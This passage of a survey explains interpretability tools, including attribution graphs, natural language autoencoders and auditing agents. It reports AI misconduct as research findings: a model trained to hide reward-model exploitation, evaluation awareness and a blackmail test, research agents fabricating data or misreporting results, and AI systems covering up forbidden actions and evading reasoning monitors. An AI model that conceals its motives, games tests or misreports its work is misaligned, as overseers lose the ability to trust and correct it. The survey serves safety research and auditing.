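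Software can help by trying every token in the model's vocabulary in a short template and listing the ones that activate the feature. Liu and colleagues compared this with starting from Neuronpedia's stored exemplars, on 100 features of Gemma 2 2B. An AI agent wrote a description from each kind of evidence, then revised it after further tests:

| Starting evidence | First score | Score after revision |
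|---|---|---|
| Stored exemplars | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Every token in a short template | 72.7% | 88.5% |

Stored exemplars were a better starting point than single tokens, probably because single tokens can't reveal a feature that needs a longer context. But further testing improved both descriptions and removed most of the difference between them.

Even a perfect description of what activates a feature leaves out how it affects the model's answer. Liu and colleagues also strengthened features and recorded which tokens became more likely. Among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, 70.7% had different meanings on the two sides. In their example, a feature might respond to cats but promote words such as "cute". A user who turned it off to stop a model mentioning cats might only make the model use words like "cute" less often.

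Strengthening a feature is a poor test of whether the model normally relies on it. When Ma and colleagues strengthened three supposed reasoning features in a Gemma model by adding twice their maximum activation, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Such a large increase could disrupt the model regardless of what the features represent.

Ablation is a better test because it removes only the activation that is already there. The user should ablate the feature on the prompt that raised the question and compare the result with the effect of ablating random features of similar strength. If the answer stays the same, other features may have compensated for the loss. If the answer changes much more than it does with the random features, the user has evidence that the feature affects the answer. Exemplars can't provide that evidence because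 they show only what activates the feature.

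## How can a tool show the steps of a computation?

Ablating a feature can show that it affected an answer, but not how. For example, several language models complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The active features might include ones for Dallas, Texas, capitals and Austin. That list would be the same whether the model inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or simply associated "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin" and activated the Texas feature as a by-product.

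An attribution graph adds the connections. It is a diagram of which features contributed to which others, from the prompt to the next token.

### Building the graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that first replaces the model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, the transcoder has a dictionary of features, but it predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so its features can stand in for a step of the computation. It is called "cross-layer" because each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

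The result is a rough copy of the model. For a small 18-layer model, the best copy predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding error nodes, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's, and by holding the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

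The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens. An edge from one feature to another is an attribution of the simplest kind, activation times weight, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Here is an invented example for a feature that promotes the word "Austin":

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge | Share of input |
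|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Say a capital | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 25% |
| Dallas | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Error node | – | – | 0.5 | 12.5% |

Dallas supplies 12.5% of the input directly. If it also supplies 80% of the input to the Texas feature, it adds 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, through Texas, for a total influence of 52.5%.

The software adds up each node's influence on the output over all paths in this way, ignoring minus signs, and prunes the nodes with the least. Without pruning, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared several settings. Completeness here is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining graph accounts for:

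| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The smallest graph is the easiest to read, but it fails to account for more than 40% of that input.

Finally, a person groups nodes that play the same role into a "supernode". In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The acronym depended only on the word starting with D, so the researchers treated the three features as one. The right grouping depends on the prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could produce all the groups they needed.

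### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" supernode activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

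Since the graph describes the corrected copy, the researchers tested it by changing features in Claude itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and Claude names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Claude gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

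The replacement is the most informative of these tests. The researchers inserted the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland and left "Dallas" in the original prompt. If Claude had relied only on an association between Dallas and Austin, it should still have answered "Austin".

The tests are less informative about how much each step normally contributes, because the researchers suppressed a supernode by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. This is a stronger change than turning the features off.

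### What the user does

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method, with an interface on Neuronpedia. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the underlying code library. A user works through these steps:

1. Choose a supported model and enter a prompt. The library traces the ten likeliest next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability.
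2. Decide how heavily to prune the graph.
3. Click on a node to see its strongest connections and its exemplars, then label it.
4. Pin the important nodes to a separate diagram and group them into supernodes.
5. Change the activations of some features and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

Neuronpedia lets people diagram the steps of a computation without writing code, and supplies automatic descriptions of the features. The page's address stores the user's labels and groups, so a colleague can open the same diagram.

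Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. So Gemma also uses the two-step route found in Claude, although redirecting it took a very large change to the features.

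Neuronpedia added steering to the graph view in August 2025. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates it on the same prompt. Suppressing the "capital" supernode made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing "Texas" made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Users can also add a feature missing from the graph, such as one for California.

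Most of the work in using an attribution graph is reading and labelling it. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that a full graph takes a researcher one to two hours. Anthropic says it takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Both figures are for experts, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that the interface takes time to learn. People had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025, but that count doesn't measure how many of them anyone labelled or tested.

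### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They built the method, so a newcomer would probably do worse. They say that even in the successful cases, they explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

Error nodes are one reason for the failures. They have no inputs, so a user who traces a path back to one can't trace it any further. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for auditors, who often want to know how a model handles strange inputs. In a joint review on Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind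 and three other organisations also report that there are often too many error nodes for users to trace the important circuits.

Fixed attention patterns cause a different problem. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects this answer to the earlier "Sally". Claude presumably drew on that word because it followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that Claude chose "B" because B was marked as correct, but not how Claude determined that. If Sandoval is right that attention at layer 10 causes Llama's mistake about 9.8 and 9.11, a standard graph would hold the faulty pattern fixed and so wouldn't explain it.

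Neuronpedia now partly remedies this with graphs that have extra nodes for attention, based on work by the research group OpenMOSS (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Clicking on one of these nodes shows which pairs of features make one token draw on another. When the graphs were released in April 2026, they worked for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

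The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Familiar names suppress Claude's "can't answer" features, which are active by default. To explain why Claude invents a fact, a user may need to know why those features were inactive. Researchers found these features by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but a user looking at a single graph has no such comparison.

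### Automating the groups and labels

To save the hours spent labelling, Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI, describe each feature from five examples and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model sorted the descriptions into supernodes, starting with the 50 most influential features, and then merged or removed some of the groups. This cost about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one of about 585.

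They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated, using only the 50 most influential features so that the groups were of similar size. A language model picked out the texts that activate a supernode with 82% accuracy for both human and software groups. When it had to pick out a member's description from ten candidates, its accuracy was 81% for software groups and 67% for human groups. The second test favours the software, which had sorted the features by the same descriptions. A person might group features by their role in the prompt, as with "digital", and form a better group that scores lower.

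The software found a supernode for the middle step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. Strengthening these supernodes generally made the right answer more likely, and turning them off made it less likely. The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known steps. It also ignores where features are active and how they connect, so it uses little of the information that a graph adds to a list of features. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes another method, which groups features by how they respond to prompts that vary a concept.

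Transluce's system, ADAG, makes more use of the connections because it groups neurons by their inputs and effects. It traces neurons instead of transcoder features. It analyzes the whole prompt because Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

ADAG then generates a description of each cluster's inputs and another of its effects, and a language model combines them into a label. On eight supernodes formed by hand, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 and an expert's scored 0.78. For effects, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's scored 0.65, but this gap may be partly because ADAG kept the best of 20 attempts at each description.

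The user still has to supply a set of related prompts and choose the number of clusters. Arora and colleagues used 64 clusters for questions about capitals. When they set the "Dallas Texas" cluster to zero, Llama's probability for "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" (presumably the start of "Oklahoma City") rose to 22.1%. This supports the two-step account, but "Austin" was still the most likely answer, so other neurons must also carry it.

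They also studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over and is in a rush. Llama may then recommend taking all five at once. The researchers formed 20 clusters, turned each off or doubled its activations, and generated 50 replies each time. These are four of the clusters:

| Cluster label | Harmful replies when off | Harmful replies when doubled |
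|---|---|---|
| (No change to the model) | 28% | 28% |
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The "pills safety redirect" cluster does what its label suggests, although turning it off also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. The label "unsafe pill advice framing" is misleading, because a developer who turned that cluster off to make Llama safer would have doubled the rate of harmful advice. "Medication safety deflection" could mean steering the user towards safety or brushing safety concerns aside, and only the experiment supports the second meaning. ADAG automates most of the interpretation, but its labels still need testing before anyone uses them to choose a repair.

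### Can a readable graph be wrong?

A graph can be small, easy to read and good at predicting the answer without matching what the model does. The clearest evidence comes from weight-sparse models, which researchers at OpenAI trained with most weights set to zero, hoping that each task would depend on a small circuit. They then pruned the model for each task, searching for the fewest nodes that could still perform it well.

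In February 2026, a researcher who repeated this work confirmed that the circuits were usually smaller than those in ordinary models and looked interpretable. He also found several ways in which the circuits didn't match the original computation.

In one test, he pruned the model for a nonsense version of a sensible task. The model normally continues a sentence about Rita with "she" and one about Leo with "he". In the nonsense version, the right continuations were "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The pruned model got more than 95% of these right with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. There is no reason to expect the original model to contain a circuit for the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled one from parts that do other things.

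Pruning also changed what individual nodes did. One node detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original, so a user who labelled it from the pruned circuit would be wrong about its role in the original model.

Another test used sentences with two names, in which the final pronoun should match the first person's gender. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The original model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. But many of the pruned circuits got almost all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

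Pruning can mislead because removing nodes changes the computation. Suppose four nodes contribute 4, 3, −3 and −2 to the score for the right answer, for a total of 2. Removing the second and third leaves the total at 2. The smaller circuit looks complete, although both removed nodes had a large effect.

Attribution graphs should be less prone to this, because their pruning keeps the most influential nodes rather than searching for a combination that gives the right answer. That expectation needs testing.

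The best way to answer the objection is to intervene in the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did in the Dallas example. They chose their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader check, comparing the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. They found a rank correlation of 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which effects are large.

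These accounts of a computation are less reliable over long chains of steps. When the researchers made the same change in the corrected copy and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew with every further layer. The case studies were also a somewhat lenient test, because the researchers typically tried an intervention at several layers and reported the result from the layer where it had the largest effect.

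A harder test would be to use a graph to predict the model's behaviour on prompts that weren't used to make the graph. The pruned circuits failed on such prompts. From the Dallas graph, a user could predict that replacing the same Texas features with California ones would also change the answer for Houston, and then test the prediction.

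## What changes when an AI system reads the internals for the user?

Reading and labelling an attribution graph takes an expert an hour or more, and several groups now leave such work to an AI system. One approach is to train a model to translate activations into sentences. Another is to let an agent choose and run the experiments and write a report for the user. Monitor's linter already has an AI system group neurons, and its user can still open a cluster to see what is in it, but a sentence or a report may not let the user inspect what it is based on.

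### Translating activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activations at one token in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they built NLAs at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives the activations in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs, called an explanation.
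2. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original list of numbers.

Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA is trained to reduce the squared error of its reconstruction, but it encodes the activations as text instead of a list of feature strengths. If the reconstructor can recover the activations from the text, the text must carry much of the same information in some form.

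The researchers report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average error ÷ average error of a constant guess)

The constant guess is the average of all the activations. If its error is 0.5 and the error of the reconstructions is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor can learn from the original activations, but nobody has correct explanations to train the verbalizer on, so it learns by reinforcement. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activations, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

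This objective doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers now first train both copies on guesses by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of it, and the verbalizer learns to produce such guesses from the activations. During reinforcement learning, a penalty limits how far the text drifts.

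The AI system's explanation is much easier to use than a graph. In Neuronpedia's public demo, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a user loads a scenario such as planning a poem, selects a token and reads the explanation, without needing a hypothesis or even a question.

### What Anthropic found with it

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one Russian case, NLA explanations referred to the language well before Claude wrote any of it, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the question. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer mistakenly left untranslated, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is good evidence that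 NLAs can be useful, because the explanations led to a prediction about the data that the researchers could check without an NLA.

In another case, a user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool replied. An attribution graph supported this, since features for "ends in 91" were active while Claude read the problem and outweighed the tool's result. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers therefore concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

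Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model represents its situation as a test. Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises them, and it may recognise them without writing so. For each transcript, the researchers generated explanations at 50 random tokens of Claude's replies. They counted the transcript as aware if an automatic grader found signs of awareness in any of the 50. These results come from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and from the company's own summary, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026):

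| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Safety test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal coding sessions | 4% |
| Ordinary use of Claude.ai | Less than 1% |

Claude never mentioned its suspicion in the test for destructive actions, so reading its replies would have given a figure of 0%.

A transcript counts as aware if the grader flags any of its 50 explanations, so the measure is sensitive to grading mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. But less than 1% of transcripts from ordinary use count as aware under the same rule, so such mistakes can't easily explain the 26%. The 4% for coding sessions comes from two transcripts out of 50, both conversations about designing evaluations.

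It is harder to tell whether the explanations reflect something Claude represents about its situation or merely the look of a benchmark question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them. They also steered Claude towards and away from representing its situation as a test, and the measure moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. Both results suggest that the measure tracks something real, but they don't show that Claude recognises a test 26% of the time, and the researchers recommend using the figures only for comparisons. In a test that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, the NLA found less awareness than Claude openly expressed, partly because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

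### How often are the explanations false?

For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Such errors are common. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 study of the method, reports on the NLA that Anthropic trained on Opus 4.6. The NLA's statements about the text were plausible 64% of the time for general themes, 28% for particular people, places or works, and 24% for details. A user should assume that a quotation or name in an explanation is wrong until they have checked it against the text.

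The same study tested how much the truth of the explanations depends on the guesses used to prepare the two copies. Its researchers trained one NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in the usual way. For another, they told Claude to make every guess false. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the statements in the explanations fitted the text:

| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
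| Plausible statements before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |

An NLA reconstructed the activations almost as well as the ordinary one even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A high FVE is therefore very weak evidence that an explanation is true. Reinforcement learning made the ordinary NLA better at reconstruction but less truthful.

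False text may carry so much information because the reconstructor needs only a small part of it. Even when Claude invented things, it usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token matters by far the most. Another possible explanation is that the false statements vary with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor can learn what each kind of error stands for.

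Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which makes a code based on wording or order unlikely. But these changes leave false statements false, so the test can't rule out errors that serve as signals.

Training does remove some kinds of nonsense. In another experiment, Claude ended every guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer at first copied this sentence, then dropped it within 100 of the 780 training steps. A sentence that never changes takes up space without helping to distinguish one list of numbers from another. Training is less likely to remove false statements that vary with the text, because they can help to distinguish the lists.

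The Qwen experiments used a small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for the same model. The Opus NLA was far more truthful, so the problem may be less severe in large models. But its FVE was lower, at 0.61, which shows that a developer can't judge truthfulness by FVE.

### What can replace the link to the evidence?

Users can catch an NLA's false statements about a passage by rereading the passage. Rereading doesn't help them check its statements about the model's reasoning, which are the purpose of using an NLA.

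A user who doubts an NLA's sentence can't open the neurons and exemplars behind it, as they could with a cluster in Monitor. The verbalizer reads the whole list of activations at once, and nobody can tell which part led to a particular sentence. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer something that seems likely but isn't in the activations. An SAE is less able to do this because it only multiplies, adds and sets negative values to zero.

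Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest several checks that could partly replace the missing link. One is whether a statement recurs. They generated explanations at each of the last ten tokens of a passage and found that true statements about the text were more likely than false ones to appear at several tokens. A tool could run this check automatically and fade out statements that occur only once. Recurrence is still weak evidence, since a verbalizer can repeat the same mistake at all ten tokens.

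Another check is to delete a statement and run the reconstructor again. On average, removing true statements increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any one statement was true.

A more informative check is to edit an explanation and change the model accordingly. Claude completes the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyme on "rabbit", and the explanation at the end of that line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave them a direction for steering:

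direction = reconstruction of the edited text − reconstruction of the original text

Adding this direction at the end of the first line made Claude rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some replies were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The steering might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, regardless of what Claude had planned.

A different experiment avoids that problem. A hidden instruction contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanations so that the formula penalised even numbers, then steered Claude with the difference between the two versions. Claude gave odd numbers much more often than when it was steered in a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it must have worked through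 something closer to the reward. But the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The user can also use a simpler decoder, the Jacobian lens, which converts activations into a list of words with one fixed table of weights per layer. It can't describe a grader or a plan in a sentence, but it also does no reasoning that could produce a plausible story. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses, though it still has to filter out spurious words. They present the result as preliminary.

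### Asking questions instead

With LatentQA, a method by Pan and colleagues, the user asks a question, and a decoder answers it from the model's activations. The training data come from conversations in which an instruction determines the answer in advance, such as one telling an assistant to bring up quantum mechanics. The decoder receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant behaves, and learns to give the known answer.

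A decoder that answers questions is convenient for an auditor who wants to know whether a model represents its situation as a test. But the question also hints at an answer. If asked whether the model treats the user as Russian, the decoder could say yes because that sounds likely. An unprompted mention of Russian from an NLA is better evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering decoders, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. On a query about electronic locks, one decoder invented an irrelevant story about memorable brand names.

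Predictive Concept Decoders, by Huang and colleagues at Transluce, restore some of the user's ability to check how an answer was derived from the activations. They reduce the activations to a few concepts from a learned list, and the decoder has to answer using only those concepts. A tool could show these concepts beside the answer, with the texts that activate them. The user would still have to check whether the concepts are labeled accurately and whether the answer follows from them.

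### Agents that run the investigation

With a decoder, the user still chooses what to examine and how to test the result. An auditing agent also makes these decisions. It talks to a model, inspects the model's internals, forms and tests hypotheses, and submits a report.

Anthropic tests such agents with an auditing game that human teams played earlier. The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation. Its training data included invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. The auditor wins if it discovers that the target knowingly exploits errors in its scoring.

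In 2025, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on data without the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating text, which a real auditor might not have.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an NLA and an SAE trained only on general text. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without access to the target's training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply and found an explanation that referred to known biases of reward models.

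The improvement is large, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. Running it more times would help only if the user could recognise a correct report. If ten independent runs each had a 13% chance of success, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one succeeded, but the user would also have to reject around nine wrong reports.

Several details make the result harder to apply to a real audit:

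- The researchers placed the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a relevant feature. NLAs at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.
- The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its own weights contained what the target had learned from the invented documents. It might have drawn on that knowledge instead of reading it from the activations. This would still help the auditor find the motivation, but the user couldn't treat the explanation as a reading of one particular token.
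- Another Claude model graded the reports. The researchers changed its instructions to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier version gave too little. They checked the new version against 22 reports that they had graded by hand.

The game also shows how an agent's assumptions can limit what a user learns. Agents that could search only the first stage of the training data did better than agents that could search all of it. The restricted agents searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once, while the others mostly looked in the later stages, apparently because they expected misbehaviour to come from there. A user who read only the final report might not learn that the agent had hardly searched the first stage.

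### Keeping an agent's work open to inspection

An agent can return evidence that a user can inspect. In work by Shone and Dunlap, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selects neurons, which the user can open to read their exemplars. To find hidden behaviours, Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They applied this to models with secret triggers, among others, and found that neurons help an auditor find the hidden behaviour. But the comparison requires the weights of both models, which few outside auditors will have.

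Goodfire has moved from tools that users operate themselves towards agents. It retired a demo and a programming interface for editing features, and in April 2026 introduced Silico, whose agent it calls a "model neuroscientist". Goodfire's own description doesn't show how often the agent's conclusions are right.

The company acknowledges that research agents may make up data when a bug blocks an experiment, present a negative result as a positive one, or mistake the effect of a bug for a discovery. All three failures can produce a well-written report with a clear conclusion, so the user can't detect them from the report alone.

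For an agent, provenance therefore has to include the experiments it ran as well as the neurons. If it tests 40 features that have no effect on an answer, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, two features will seem to matter on average. Those two look like solid findings if the report mentions only them, but a list of all 40 tests would make the user suspicious. The user also needs the prompts, code and raw results, so someone else can repeat the important test with new prompts. Repeating it takes some expertise, but much less time than running the whole investigation by hand.

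### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks. That aim has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. The team now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

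This is urgent partly because models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. People investigating such incidents often need to know why a model acted as it did, and the model's own account may not include the reason.

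Lindsey therefore sees an urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, but says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can already be useful, because an alarm only has to direct someone to the right part of a transcript, where they can look for other evidence. False alarms waste time, but the more serious risk is that people will assume nothing is wrong when a monitor doesn't raise an alarm.

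An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so reading a transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce about five million tokens of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read transcripts much longer than that, and agents' transcripts are often longer. An auditor who uses an NLA on a long transcript has to choose which parts to read and can miss whatever happens in the others, which makes it harder to interpret a failure to find anything.

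## Do people understand or judge models better with these tools?

Even an accurate tool can leave its users with the wrong idea of a model, for instance if they take a monitor's silence as proof that nothing is wrong. Whether this happens is a question for experiments with people. These experiments measure at least four outcomes, and a tool can improve one without improving the others:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
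|---|---|
| Liking the tool | Ask users whether it was clear and helpful |
| Predicting the model | Have users say what the model will do, and compare this with what it does |
| Finding a fault | Plant a fault and count the users who notice it |
| Trusting the model to the right degree | Check whether users accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones |

### Tools that people like

It is easier to measure whether people like a tool than whether it helps them understand or judge a model. Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026), in *NeuroViz*, had 31 graduate students try seven tools that visualise neural networks, for five to seven minutes each. These included the researchers' own tool, NeuroViz, which animates the training of a small network. In a questionnaire afterwards, the students rated NeuroViz highest for usability (81 out of 100) and trust (4.2 out of 5). Its three-point lead in usability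 over TensorFlow Playground, the most similar of the other tools, was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't test what the students had learned, for example by asking them which way a weight would move in the next training step.

People can like a tool that doesn't measurably change what they do. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Before chatting with it, 42 of them saw a circular chart of predictions, based on the model's activations, for traits such as empathy, honesty and toxicity. The others saw only definitions of the traits.

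| Measure | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the instructions | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 9.13 | 8.19 |
| Satisfaction with the chatbot (1–7) | 5.97 | 6.21 |
| Trust in the chatbot (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.60 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. The two groups ended up with chatbots that had similar personalities, and they were equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet those who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05.

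Even the higher trust may not be due to the chart. The group that saw the chart had reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust was similar in both groups.

More trust would also be the wrong result if the chatbot didn't deserve it. The chart was least accurate at measuring hallucination, the tendency to make things up. When the researchers tested it on instructions written to produce different levels of each trait, those levels accounted for 34% of the variation in the hallucination score, compared with 90% for the best-measured trait. The chart gave one participant a good reason to trust the chatbot less. The participant had asked for honesty, saw on the chart that honesty had low priority, and then received false information from the chatbot.

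A dashboard can also show what a model assumes about its user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces TalkTuner, which uses probes to estimate demographic details, such as the user's age and gender, from the model's activations and lets the user change them. Karny and colleagues report that TalkTuner improved users' experience and their sense of transparency. These results again mostly measure how much people liked the tool. But unlike a chart alone, the controls let a user run a small experiment by changing the assumed age, asking the same question again and seeing whether the answer differs.

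### Predicting how a chatbot behaves

Neuronpedia lists MIT Media Lab's Drift Calibrator but gives no results for it. The lab has published a controlled study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which tested a display for drift on 246 people. Drift means gradual changes in a chatbot's behaviour over a conversation.

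The display covers six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each trait, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer questions under instructions to show the trait, and again under instructions to show its opposite. Subtracting the average activations of the second set from those of the first gives a direction, v. During a chat, the software takes the activations a at the last token of the user's message and calculates:

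score = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖²

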